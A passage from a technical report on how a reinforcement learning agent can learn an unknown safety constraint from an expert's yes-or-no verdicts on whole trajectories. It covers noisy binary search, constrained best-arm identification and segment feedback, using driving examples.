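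Changing the question can sometimes separate the explanations. In *The length of a piece of string*, people judged which of two lines was larger or, in another condition, which was smaller. If the lines really look different to them, the two curves coincide once the answers are put on the same scale. If people favour one response when in doubt, the curves move in opposite directions. For the cyclist, we could ask "Was that acceptable?" about some overtakes and "Was that unacceptable?" about others. An expert who tends to say no when unsure might then appear to have a boundary of 1.7 m on the first question and 1.3 m on the second, and the midpoint would be a reasonable estimate. But an expert who is more cautious than the rule requires will answer consistently under both wordings, and the agent will learn 1.8 m. Detecting this requires a few overtakes whose true status is known from another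 source.

If the agent gets only one verdict per trajectory, it can't tell an unsure expert from a population that disagrees. Suppose each passenger has a fixed limit, and these limits follow a logistic distribution with a mean of 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 36 cm. Then 62% of passengers accept a gap of 1.6 m, and at every gap the share who accept matches the logistic curve with a slope of 5. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to ask the same person about the same overtake twice. At 1.6 m, an unsure expert whose answers are independent gives matching answers only 53% of the time, while a passenger with a fixed limit always does.

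## How many answers does it take to find the best feasible option?

The number of answers needed depends on how often the expert is wrong, and even more on whether mistakes become more common near the boundary. Both effects appear in a search for a single threshold.

### Searching for one threshold

Suppose the agent knows that the minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist is one of eight values, from 1.1 m to 1.8 m in steps of 0.1 m. If the expert never errs, the agent can find the right one with three questions. It first asks about an overtake at 1.45 m, and a no leaves the four candidates from 1.5 m upwards. A yes at 1.65 m then leaves 1.5 m and 1.6 m, and a yes at 1.55 m leaves only 1.5 m. Each answer halves the list, so n candidates take log₂ n questions.

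Now suppose the expert gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, however large or small the gap is. The agent can't delete candidates any more, so it keeps a probability for each one, starting at 12.5%. After a no at 1.45 m, it multiplies the probabilities of the four candidates that agree with the answer by 0.8 and those of the other four by 0.2, then rescales them all to add up to 1. The candidates from 1.5 m upwards now have 20% each and the others 5% each. The agent then picks the question that splits the probability most evenly, and repeats.

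Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, estimate the number of answers by counting bits. It takes log₂ n bits to identify one of n candidates, and an answer with flip rate p supplies about

I(p) = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a flip rate of 20%, each answer carries about 0.28 bits, so eight candidates take about 3/0.28 ≈ 11 answers on average. The number of answers grows slowly with the length of the list, and a thousand candidates take about 36.

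The figure of 11 is idealized because it assumes that some question always splits the probability exactly in half. After the first no above, the most even split available is 40–60, at either 1.55 m or 1.65 m. The figure also leaves out how sure the agent must be at the end. Dereniowski and colleagues give an algorithm that picks at random between the two questions that split the probability most evenly, and they prove that it needs on average at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/I(p) answers, where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong result. For eight candidates and δ = 5%, this comes to 37. They also quote a sharper formula by Gu and Xu, whose main terms come to about 14, though it is meant for long lists. Alternatively, the agent can ask each of the three questions 11 times and go with the majority, which takes 33 answers and is right about 97% of the time if the expert's mistakes are independent.

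### When errors are more common near the boundary

With a constant flip rate, an answer about a borderline overtake is as reliable as any other. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) point out that in many applications the comparison gets much harder close to the target. One of their examples is finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population.

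An expert with the logistic link from the previous section behaves this way. Suppose the agent repeats a question about one gap and goes with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed yes rate after n answers differs from the true rate by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). If t is the distance between the true yes rate and 50%, then n = ln(40)/(2t²) answers are enough for 95% confidence that the majority is correct.

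| Gap | Shortfall from the 1.5 m rule | P(yes) | Answers for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 50 cm | 0.08 | 11 |
| 1.3 m | 20 cm | 0.27 | 35 |
| 1.4 m | 10 cm | 0.38 | about 120 |
| 1.46 m | 4 cm | 0.45 | about 740 |
| 1.49 m | 1 cm | 0.49 | about 12,000 |

Telling a 45% approval rate from a 50% one therefore takes about 740 answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative figure because it has to hold for every possible yes rate and covers errors in both directions. By the usual normal approximation, the majority of about 270 answers would be right 95% of the time here. Under either calculation, halving the distance to the boundary roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

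The agent needs far fewer answers if it doesn't have to find the exact threshold. In *Noisy binary search and its applications*, Karp and Kleinberg (2007) consider a row of n biased coins, sorted by their unknown probability of heads, and look for a place in the row where that probability crosses a target, to within a tolerance ε. Their algorithms need a number of flips proportional to log(n)/ε², and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

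The constant can be large, however. Gretta and Price estimate that the two algorithms by Karp and Kleinberg beat repetition only on lists far longer than any practical one. Gretta and Price's algorithm comes close to the limit set by the information in each answer. For a billion candidates and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, repetition used 2.3 times as many answers as their algorithm. With a tolerance of 5 points around a target of 50%, an answer in the hardest case carries only about 0.007 bits. The calculation that gave 11 answers for eight candidates at a constant flip rate of 20% would then give about 415.

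### Many features and a known reward

A car's controller has several features that matter for safety, so the boundary is no longer a single number. Lindner and colleagues call their version of the problem constrained linear best-arm identification. An "arm" is an option the agent can try, by analogy with the arm of a slot machine. The problem has these parts:

- There is a finite list of options. Each has a vector x of d features, such as the average time a controller spends off the street.
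- The reward of an option is θ·x, and the agent knows the weights θ.
- The cost is w·x, and the agent doesn't know the weights w. An option is feasible if w·x ≤ b. If b is unknown too, the agent can treat it as the weight of a constant feature.
- When the agent asks about an option, it receives w·x plus random noise. Yes-or-no verdicts fit this form through the linear-probability model in the previous section.
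- The agent must name the feasible option with the highest reward, be wrong with a probability of at most δ, and use as few questions as possible.

The agent doesn't have to ask about every option, because all the costs depend on the same d weights. If it learns from some controllers how much leaving the street matters, it can predict the cost of others that leave the street more or less often.

### The lower bound

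How many questions would even the best possible method need? Let λ(x) be the share of questions that go to option x, and let A = Σ λ(x) x xᵀ be a matrix that records how well those questions cover the features. For noise with a variance of 1, the estimated cost of x after N questions has a variance of V(x)/N, where V(x) = xᵀA⁻¹x. Write m(x) = b − w·x for the margin, as before. Lindner and colleagues prove that

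E[N] ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max V(x)/m(x)²

where the maximum covers only the options with at least as much reward as the best feasible one.

V(x)/m(x)² is the uncertainty about an option divided by its squared distance to the boundary. For δ = 5%, the constant in front is about 4.2. The bound therefore requires the standard error of the estimated cost to fall to about half the option's distance from the boundary, for every option that matters.

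The proof compares the true weights w with slightly different weights w + e that would lead to a different answer. After N questions, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true weights is on average ½N eᵀAe, and this has to reach ln(1/(2.4δ)) before the agent can tell the two apart. The alternative with the smallest eᵀAe is therefore the hardest to rule out. An alternative changes the answer only if it makes the best feasible option infeasible or makes a higher-reward option feasible. Either way, the cost of a single option x has to cross the boundary. The smallest eᵀAe that achieves this is m(x)²/V(x), which gives the bound.

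Knowing the reward reduces the number of questions needed, because options with less reward than the best feasible one don't affect which option is the best feasible one, whether they are feasible or not. This argument therefore leaves them out.

Consider an example with five controllers, listed from fastest to slowest, where a controller is feasible if at most half the answers reject it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that an answer about one controller gives no information about the others. The best split of the questions then makes the maximum in the bound equal to the sum of 1/m² over the controllers that matter.

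| Controller | Share of noes | Feasible | 1/m² | Does the agent need to settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fastest) | 0.80 | no | 11 | yes, A would win if it were feasible |
| B | 0.30 | yes | 25 | yes, B is the answer |
| C | 0.45 | yes | 400 | no |
| D | 0.55 | no | 400 | no |
| E (slowest) | 0.10 | yes | 6 | no |

If we treat the noise as normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for yes-or-no answers, the bound for A and B together is about 38 answers. The same formula gives about 890 answers for sorting all five controllers into feasible and infeasible, almost all of them for C and D. The agent saves the most answers when the slower options are close to the boundary. If D had been faster than B, the agent would also have had to determine whether D was feasible, and the bound would have risen to about 460.

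*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) covers the case where the reward is also unknown. Its example is a search for the most potent drug that is safe enough, where potency and toxicity require separate experiments. In its lower bound, the agent has to rule out each less potent drug by whichever test is easier, potency or feasibility, and confirm the winner on both. Each potency comparison adds one over the squared difference in potency to the sum. If the speeds of B and C were unknown and differed by 0.05 on a comparable scale, comparing them would add 400 to the sum for C and another 400 for B.

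Lindner and colleagues show that the best achievable maximum of V(x)/m(x)² is at most d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the distance from the boundary to the closest option on the list. Some problems reach this limit, for example when the options' features are linearly independent and all the options are equally close to the boundary. An answer about one option then doesn't help with the others. Doubling the number of features doubles the limit, and halving C quadruples it.

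### Adaptive Constraint Learning

The best split of the questions depends on the true costs, so the agent can't calculate it in advance. Adaptive Constraint Learning, or ACOL, the algorithm that Lindner and colleagues propose, approximates it in rounds. At the start, every option is undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. **Plan the questions.** The agent divides the round's questions so that the largest V(x) among the undecided options is as small as possible.
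2. **Ask them and fit the cost.** It estimates the weights from the answers by least squares, and calculates an interval for each option's cost. The interval is wider for options with a larger V(x), and wider if the list is long or δ is small.
3. **Update the undecided list.** An option leaves the list once its whole interval is above the threshold (infeasible) or at or below it (feasible), or once the agent has found a feasible option with more reward.
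4. **Check whether to stop.** If no undecided options remain, the agent returns the feasible option with the most reward. Otherwise, it plans a new round whose intervals will be half as wide.

In the example with five controllers, the agent eliminates C, D and E as soon as B's interval is entirely below the limit, even though it doesn't yet know which side of the boundary C and D are on.

Halving the width takes four times as many answers, so the rounds get longer quickly. In each round, the agent discards the answers from earlier rounds, because the confidence intervals in step 2 are valid only if the agent chose the questions without looking at the answers it uses in the fit. This wastes less than half of the answers, since most come from the last round.

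After about log₂(1/C) rounds, the intervals are narrower than the distance from the boundary to the closest option, so the undecided list must be empty. If T is that number of rounds and K the number of options, the total number of answers is, apart from small rounding terms, at most

8 T ln(K T²/δ²) × H

where H is the smallest possible value of the maximum of V(x)/m(x)² over all the options. With probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is correct. The bound resembles the lower bound except for the logarithmic factors and the set of options in the maximum. The lower bound counts only options at least as rewarding as the best feasible one, but the agent doesn't know which option that is until the end. Lindner and colleagues also prove a tighter version that counts only the options still undecided in each round.

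The guarantee requires many answers. For a list of 100 options with nine features and δ = 5%, the formula for round length gives about 3,000 answers in the first round. If the undecided options stay as hard to measure, the second round takes about 14,000 and the third about 59,000.

The greedy variant, G-ACOL, does not work in rounds. At each step, it queries the expert about the undecided option with the widest confidence interval, adds the answer to the earlier ones, updates the list, and checks whether it can stop. Because each question depends on earlier answers, G-ACOL needs a different kind of confidence interval, which is wider by a factor of about √d. The guarantee on the number of questions is correspondingly weaker, but the final answer is still correct with high probability.

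### The synthetic tests

Lindner and colleagues first tried these algorithms on artificial problems with numerical feedback. In one problem, only two options matter, one with a cost just below the threshold and one just above. The others are feasible but have no reward, and each has its own feature, so asking about it reveals nothing about the two that matter. A good algorithm should quickly stop asking about the others.

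The number of questions ACOL needed stayed about the same as the researchers added irrelevant options. The number grew for a method that reduces uncertainty evenly across all options and for one that picks questions at random. Both use the same stopping rule as ACOL, so the difference comes from which questions they ask.

The other problem used options scattered at random over a sphere, and the two options closest to each other determined the boundary. ACOL again needed fewer questions than both alternatives, and in both problems it came close to an "oracle" that chooses its questions using the true costs. Every method found the right option in every test, but the number of questions varied widely.

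G-ACOL did worse than ACOL when both used the intervals required by the theory, because those intervals are so wide. Lindner and colleagues then tuned the width of the intervals. With narrower intervals, the greedy methods needed several orders of magnitude fewer questions and still always found the right option. G-ACOL was usually the best of them, but on the sphere it did worse than a simpler rule that asks about the undecided option with the highest reward.

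### The driving test

The most relevant test for this report's problem is the driving simulator from the first section, this time with the constraint unknown. The agent had a list of controllers that the researchers had computed beforehand, and a simulated expert answered yes or no about each one it chose to try. In the base scenario, where the car should hold a target speed:

- ACOL was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee, and needed about 100,000 answers.
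- With tuned intervals, the number fell to about 1,000, but without a guarantee that the result is correct.

The other two scenarios gave similar results.

Noise explains much of the first number. Its standard deviation can be up to ten times as large for yes-or-no answers as for the numerical feedback in the synthetic tests. The number of answers needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the variance, so the agent may need up to a hundred times as many answers.

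The second number is more encouraging, but it depends on having chosen the right width. Lindner and colleagues tried a range of widths and found that the methods always returned the correct controller above a certain width, but not always below it. They could find this width because they knew the true constraint. Someone working with a real expert can't check the result this way, and would have to choose the width in a simulation and hope that it carries over. There is some evidence that it does, since a width chosen with a little tuning on one of the two synthetic problems also worked on the other.

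### What these numbers mean for a human expert

Human answers take time, unlike simulated ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which people compared short clips, estimates that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Other studies report much slower rates. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing four signals for a robot took 27 seconds per query on average. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on assistive robots, participants completed only about 41 comparisons before a 30-minute limit and were severely fatigued by then.

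| Rate from | Time per answer | 1,000 answers | 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* | 27 seconds | 7.5 hours | 750 hours |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | 44 seconds | 12 hours | 1,200 hours |

Judging one trajectory is probably quicker than comparing two, since the expert has only one clip to watch. Even so, one person could not realistically give 100,000 answers. A paid expert could give a thousand at the fast rate, but would find it unpleasant at the slow ones. A company could split the work among many people, but they may not agree on what is acceptable.

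Studies with volunteers use far fewer questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), each participant answered ten questions for each of two robot tasks. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities if the expert never errs. If each answer has a 20% chance of being flipped, they carry fewer than three bits, enough to pick one of about seven. An agent with so few answers has to start with a good idea of what the constraint might be.

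The agent can also settle for less than the best feasible option. Lindner and colleagues suggest a version that can stop at any time and recommend the best option found feasible so far. If the intervals are valid, stopping early sacrifices reward but not safety. In the five-controller example, an agent that stopped before determining whether B was feasible might recommend E, which is slow but clearly acceptable. This seems a sensible compromise for a safety constraint, because the agent uses the expert's time to look for a faster controller and never relies on a doubtful one.

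Another way to need fewer answers is to treat any option within a chosen tolerance of the boundary as infeasible, much as a search for one threshold can stop once it is close enough. The number of answers would then depend on the tolerance instead of on C, which could be tiny. This might reject a slightly faster controller for the car because its approval rate is only 51%, but that would be a minor loss.

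Often the number of answers is fixed in advance, for example because the expert is available for only an hour. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) studies this case when the reward and cost are unknown and each step gives a noisy numerical measurement of both. Its algorithm's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of measurements, at the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve in the long run. That rate depends on the true rewards and costs, which the agent doesn't know, so after an hour of answers it can name its best guess but can't use the rate to calculate how likely that guess is to be right.

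Learning from yes-or-no answers need not take many more answers than learning from numbers if the agent can also choose the threshold for a "yes". In *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback*, Luong, Dinh and colleagues (2026) consider a seller who offers a price to each new buyer and observes only whether the buyer accepts. By varying the price, the seller can estimate the average value that buyers place on the product. This requires more buyers than seeing each buyer's value directly, by a factor that grows only with log(σ/Δ), where σ bounds the spread of the values and Δ is the gap between the best option and the others. They prove that this factor is unavoidable when the agent knows only a bound on the distribution's variance.

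A passenger who answers "Was that acceptable?" applies their own fixed threshold, so the result doesn't apply directly. It would apply better to questions with an adjustable threshold, such as "Did the car come closer than 1.2 m?", but these require the agent to already know what to measure.

### A finite list and one linear constraint

ACOL chooses from a finite list of controllers that someone has to prepare beforehand, so it can't do better than the best feasible controller on that list. Lengthening the list adds few answers by itself, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of K. In the example above, going from 100 options to a million makes the first round less than twice as long. But a longer list will usually include options closer to the boundary, and the number of answers these require grows with 1/C². If the agent can adjust its policy continuously, as in most reinforcement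 learning, some policies are arbitrarily close to the boundary, and the agent can't find the exact best one with any finite number of noisy answers, so it needs a tolerance.

The assumption of a single linear cost is also restrictive. Suppose passengers reject a ride if it is either too fast or too jerky. A weighted sum of speed and jerkiness can't match this rule exactly, because it would let a very smooth ride make up for excessive speed. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that one constraint may not be enough in such cases, and expect their approach to extend to several linear constraints that must all hold.

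Cai and Kandasamy analyse several constraints that the agent can test separately, though without shared features, and find that rejecting an option is easier than approving it. Suppose the limit on each of three constraints is 0.5. An option with values of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.3 clearly fails the first, so the agent needs to establish only that, which adds 1/0.4² ≈ 6 to the sum in the lower bound. An option with values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 is feasible, but the agent has to check all three constraints, which adds 25 + 100 + 11 = 136. For the passengers, this would mean asking separately whether the ride was too fast and whether it was too jerky, because one verdict on the whole ride doesn't reveal which limit it broke.

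*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) covers more general unknown linear constraints. It finds that the number of answers needed depends strongly on which constraints limit the best solution. This adds a difficulty, because the agent has to identify those constraints from estimates that still contain errors.

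## What is lost when the expert judges whole trajectories and not single steps?

The algorithms in the previous section choose from a list of controllers whose features the agent already knows. Most reinforcement learning agents have no such list. They also don't know the environment's dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), so they can't predict which trajectories a policy will produce. They have to use the same runs to learn both where their actions lead and what the expert accepts, and the expert gives only one yes or no at the end of each run.

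### Learning from one label per run

Chatterji and colleagues prove that an agent can learn this way. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the probability of a yes is the logistic function μ of w·φ(ξ). The agent tries to get as many yeses as possible. Its regret is how many fewer yeses it gets, in expectation, than the best policy over N episodes.

Before each episode, the agent goes through five steps:

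1. It fits weights ŵ to the past verdicts by minimising the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights.
2. It calculates how far its estimated probability of a yes could be from the truth for each trajectory.
3. It estimates the dynamics by counting. If braking on a wet road led to a skid in 3 of 20 attempts, it puts the probability of a skid at 15%.
4. It gives each trajectory an optimistic score, which is the estimated probability of a yes plus the possible error from step 2 (capped at 1), plus a bonus for each action it has rarely tried in that state.
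5. It runs the policy with the highest average score.

The possible error in step 2 comes from a confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all trajectories and all episodes t:

|μ(w·φ(ξ)) − μ(ŵ·φ(ξ))| ≤ √κ × βₜ × √(φ(ξ)ᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ φ(ξ))

The matrix Σₜ is κ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past trajectories, so it measures how well those trajectories cover the features. The last factor is small if the expert has judged many similar trajectories. The confidence radius βₜ grows only logarithmically with t, up to a fixed power. The constant κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get.

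Optimism works because a policy scores high only if it is good or the agent is unsure about it. The agent loses little by running a good policy, and running one it is unsure about reduces its uncertainty. The errors in step 2, added up over the trajectories the agent runs, grow only as √N, and so does the regret. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes.

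Regret grows as √N whether the agent sees a reward after every step or only one label per episode. With one label per episode, however, √N is multiplied by larger factors that depend on H, the number of states, the number of features d, and κ.

These factors are enormous. Suppose there are only two features, past trajectories cover both equally well, the log-odds of a yes stay within ±5, and δ is 5%. The possible error given by the formula then falls to 0.1 only after about 10¹⁸ episodes. The result shows how regret grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many verdicts a real agent needs.

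### Why the best policy may depend on history

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can choose its best action from the current state alone, and a policy that does so is called Markovian. This works because rewards add up over steps, so what happened earlier doesn't change the value of what comes next. The probability that the expert says yes to a trajectory is not a sum over its steps.

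Suppose a car is equally likely to reach the same junction after a good first half, with log-odds of +3 that the expert says yes, or a bad one, with log-odds of −3. The car can wait, which leaves the log-odds unchanged, or squeeze into a gap in the traffic, which raises or lowers them by 4 with equal probability.

| First half | Chance of a yes if it waits | If it takes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.63 |
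| Bad | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The best policy is to wait after a good start and take the gap after a bad one, which gets a yes 66% of the time. Any policy that looks only at the junction gets a yes 50% of the time. The better policy is also worrying for safety, since a car that will probably be rejected anyway has little to lose by taking a risk.

This dependence makes planning hard. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and stores one value per state. If history matters, it must store one value per history, and with 10 states and 5 actions there are about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step histories. Chatterji and colleagues therefore can't guarantee that the agent can carry out step 5 in a reasonable time.

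They get around this by assuming that the features are sum-decomposable, meaning that φ(ξ) is a sum of contributions from each step. The number of steps spent speeding qualifies, but the closest distance to another car during the whole trip doesn't. The planner then needs to track only running totals. The error term in the score is still not a sum, so they replace it with a sum of per-step error terms. This sum is never smaller than the original term, so the agent stays optimistic.

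The other assumption, explorability, keeps that sum from getting too large. For every direction in feature space, some policy must produce trajectories that go at least a distance ω in that direction on average, so the agent can collect data about every weight. Features at different steps must also be orthogonal, so what the agent learns about speeding at step 3 doesn't help it at step 7. A car with six features and 20 steps would need 120 weights instead of six.

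With these assumptions, an approximate form of dynamic programming finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. But the agent has to run a special exploration policy with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth episode, and its regret grows as N^(2/3). Reducing the average regret per episode tenfold now takes a thousand times as many episodes. Exploring in every direction is also hard to accept in driving, where one direction may mean moving closer to other cars.

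*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, by Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), avoids the problem by changing the goal. The agent still learns from yes-or-no labels, but it maximises the average of w·φ(ξ) instead of the probability of a yes. Each step then contributes separately, so ordinary planning works. In the junction example, waiting and taking the gap are equally good by this measure.

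If the constraint limits the average cost, the agent doesn't need to remember its history. But if the constraint requires a certain fraction of trajectories to be acceptable, as Low and colleagues' does, the agent needs its history to tell whether the current trajectory is already unacceptable and so can't get any worse.

### Why near-certain verdicts carry little information

The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/μ′(z), where μ′(z) is the slope of the logistic curve at log-odds z. Since μ′ = μ(1 − μ),

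1/μ′(z) = eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ

With Chatterji and colleagues' limit of B on the size of the log-odds, κ is roughly exp(B).

| Log-odds | P(yes) | 1/μ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

For the expert who judges cyclist overtakes with a slope of 5 per metre, the log-odds of approval are 0 at a gap of 1.5 m and 5 at 2.5 m. Widening the gap by 10 cm raises the approval rate from 50% to 62% at 1.5 m, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% at 2.5 m, a change that is very hard to detect. The agent needs about 38 times as many answers at 2.5 m as at 1.5 m to estimate the log-odds equally precisely.

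This is consistent with the earlier finding that overtakes close to the boundary take the most answers to classify. The agent needs more answers to find out which side of the boundary these overtakes are on, but each answer also reveals more about the weights, which helps the agent judge other overtakes.

### Cutting the trajectory into segments

If the expert's certainty builds up from step to step, near-certain verdicts are common on long trajectories. Du and colleagues study whether shorter pieces help by cutting each episode of H steps into m equal segments and giving the agent feedback on each one. They compare feedback that reports a segment's total reward plus noise with yes-or-no feedback whose log-odds equal the total reward.

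With noisy totals, the best achievable regret is the same for any number of segments m, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments give the agent more observations, but each one covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel out. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10, whether the expert reports it all at once or as ten subtotals.

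With yes-or-no answers, the regret bound contains the factor exp(H r/2m), where r is the largest possible reward per step. This factor reflects the same effect as κ, because a segment's log-odds can reach H r/m, at which point √κ is about exp(H r/2m). So most of what is lost by judging whole trajectories comes from the yes-or-no format, which hides differences among clearly good trajectories and among clearly bad ones.

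Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor. In their hard case, every option earns close to the maximum reward, and the agent has to find the slightly better ones. If the best option has log-odds of 10 per segment and another has 9.5, the expert rejects the first about once in 22,000 segments and the second about once in 13,000, so the agent gets a yes for almost every segment from both.

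They also tested this in simulation, with r = 0.5 and 100-step episodes split into 1 to 100 segments. With yes-or-no answers, the regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. The number of segments barely affected regret in a smaller problem that used totals as feedback.

Liu and colleagues, whose work on segments extends these results to environments with too many states to list, prove a slightly stronger lower bound, proportional to exp(H r/2m) × d√(Km) for K episodes. We can also use this bound to help decide how finely to cut trajectories into segments. The table uses H = 100 and r = 0.5, and its last two columns give the bound's relative average loss per episode.

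| Segments | Steps in each | Highest P(yes) | Relative loss, same number of episodes | Relative loss, same number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | almost exactly 1 | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 0.99995 | 330 | 740 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.993 | 39 | 120 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.88 | 14 | 68 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.73 | 12 | 82 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.62 | 13 | 130 |

The first row means that the agent learns practically nothing in any realistic number of episodes. It doesn't mean that the agent can lose 70 billion times as much, since the loss in one episode can't exceed 100 here. If the expert's time is scarce, segments of about four steps are the best choice in this example, and judging single steps is almost twice as bad. This is only a rough guide, because it compares lower bounds and assumes that every answer takes the expert equally long.

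Segments don't have to be equally long. Du and colleagues suggest asking people about natural pieces of a drive, such as crossing an intersection or parking, which will usually differ in length. Liu and colleagues find that equal segments do best under the standard analysis, because each segment's contribution grows exponentially with its length, so a single long one can outweigh the rest. They leave open whether a better method could benefit from unequal segments, and they don't account for the fact that people may find natural pieces easier to judge.

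The exponential factor also depends on the logistic model's doubtful assumption that the expert's certainty grows with trajectory length. Without this assumption, the disadvantage of long trajectories could be much smaller than these bounds imply.

### What carries over to an unknown constraint

The agents studied by Chatterji et al. and Du et al. maximise the quantity that the expert labels. Neither paper covers an agent that maximises a known reward subject to a constraint it learns from the labels.

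The estimation method and the confidence bound also apply to an agent with a known reward, because they depend on the trajectories and verdicts and not on the agent's goal. The agent can use them to calculate a range for the probability that the expert would accept a given trajectory.

Optimism doesn't carry over as easily to the constraint, because an agent that is optimistic about it will run doubtful trajectories. Sridharan and Yoo deal with this by keeping one set of actions that might be safe and a smaller set that are almost certainly safe. The agent looks for good actions in the larger set, then converts its choice into one from the smaller set. But their agent chooses single actions and has no dynamics to learn. Regret alone is also no longer enough to measure success, since an agent can get more reward than the best feasible policy by breaking the constraint.

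The exponential lower bound may not apply here either, because it comes from having to rank trajectories that the expert would almost always accept. An agent with a known reward doesn't need that ranking if each trajectory only has to be on the right side of the boundary, where the logistic curve is steepest. But if the constraint limits the average cost, the agent also has to know how far the clearly good and clearly bad trajectories are from the boundary.

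*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers part of the full problem, the case where the dynamics are unknown but the agent can observe the cost. It bounds the regret for an agent that may exceed the cost threshold slightly and for one that must not exceed it. The second agent plans with a tighter threshold to leave a buffer.

Two papers on human feedback come closer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses verdicts on single trajectories to adjust the penalty weight λ, and proves that its algorithms converge to the best feasible policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps every policy feasible during training, with high probability, if the agent starts from a policy known to be safe.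 In both papers, the reward is unknown too, and people reveal it by comparing pairs of trajectories.

Chen and colleagues ask several people about each trajectory and convert the share who say yes back into a margin. If six out of eight say yes, the estimated log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. If all eight say yes, the formula gives infinity, so they replace the ends of the curve with straight lines. They then average over many trajectories to get the policy's margin.

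To get within about ε of the best reward, their algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ answers, which is 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. With direct measurements of reward and cost, the best comparable result needs ε⁻⁶ trajectories. Knowing the reward wouldn't reduce the ε⁻⁸ term, which comes from the verdicts on the constraint. The constants also depend on the largest value of 1/μ′. With a logistic link, this is about 790 for the discount factor of 0.85 in their simulated test, but about 10⁴³ for a discount factor of 0.99. Even in the less demanding version of that test, with six states and three constraints, each run used about 25 million simulated verdicts, not counting the comparisons.

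Their algorithm also never fits a cost function. It estimates only how far the current policy is from the boundary and how small changes to the policy would affect that distance, so training leaves no learned constraint to reuse for another task. None of these papers gives a bound for an agent that knows the reward, gets one noisy verdict per trajectory, and learns a reusable constraint.

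## How is a verdict on a whole trajectory traced to its steps?

No theorem covers the full problem, but practical methods turn verdicts on trajectories into a cost for each step. A standard constrained method can then use these costs to improve the policy. The practical methods differ mainly in what they assume about how the expert reaches a verdict.

### One unsafe step is enough for a no

As mentioned earlier, the expert in RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) rejects a segment for even one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues expect people to apply this rule more consistently than one that involves counting unsafe steps or using their own judgement. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step is safe, the probability that the expert accepts the segment is the product over its steps:

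P(yes) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ, aₜ)

If a ten-step segment has nine steps with probability 0.99 and one with 0.2, multiplying the ten probabilities gives a 0.18 probability of a yes, so a single doubtful step makes a no likely.

We can learn p by maximising the likelihood of the verdicts, so that a rejected segment adds −log(1 − P(yes)) to the loss, but this works only for short segments. If a network gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% probability of being safe, P(yes) is the product 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the network predicts a no almost with certainty.

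Training changes each step's probability according to the gradient of the loss. For a rejected segment with overall probability P, the gradient for a step with probability p is P/(p(1 − P)). That is about 0.00004 in this example, so the network learns almost nothing from the verdict about which step was unsafe. If training on accepted segments has raised P to 0.999, the gradient for a rejected segment is about 1,000. When Chirra and colleagues ran a few training steps on whole-trajectory verdicts, the gradients were large at first and then quickly vanished or exploded.

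Computer scientists call this type of problem multiple-instance learning. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) describes its original application, drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to a target if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape fits. In our problem, the trajectory corresponds to the molecule, and an unsafe step corresponds to a shape that fits.

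Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of labelled groups a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the group size, which is far milder than the exponential factor in the previous section. But their result is about predicting the verdict on a group and doesn't guarantee that the learner can classify single items. If every group contains both a positive and a negative item, every label is positive and the learner can't tell the two kinds apart. Similarly, if a car hits something on every training run, the expert rejects every run and the learner can't tell the safe steps from the unsafe ones.

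### Giving every step its segment's label

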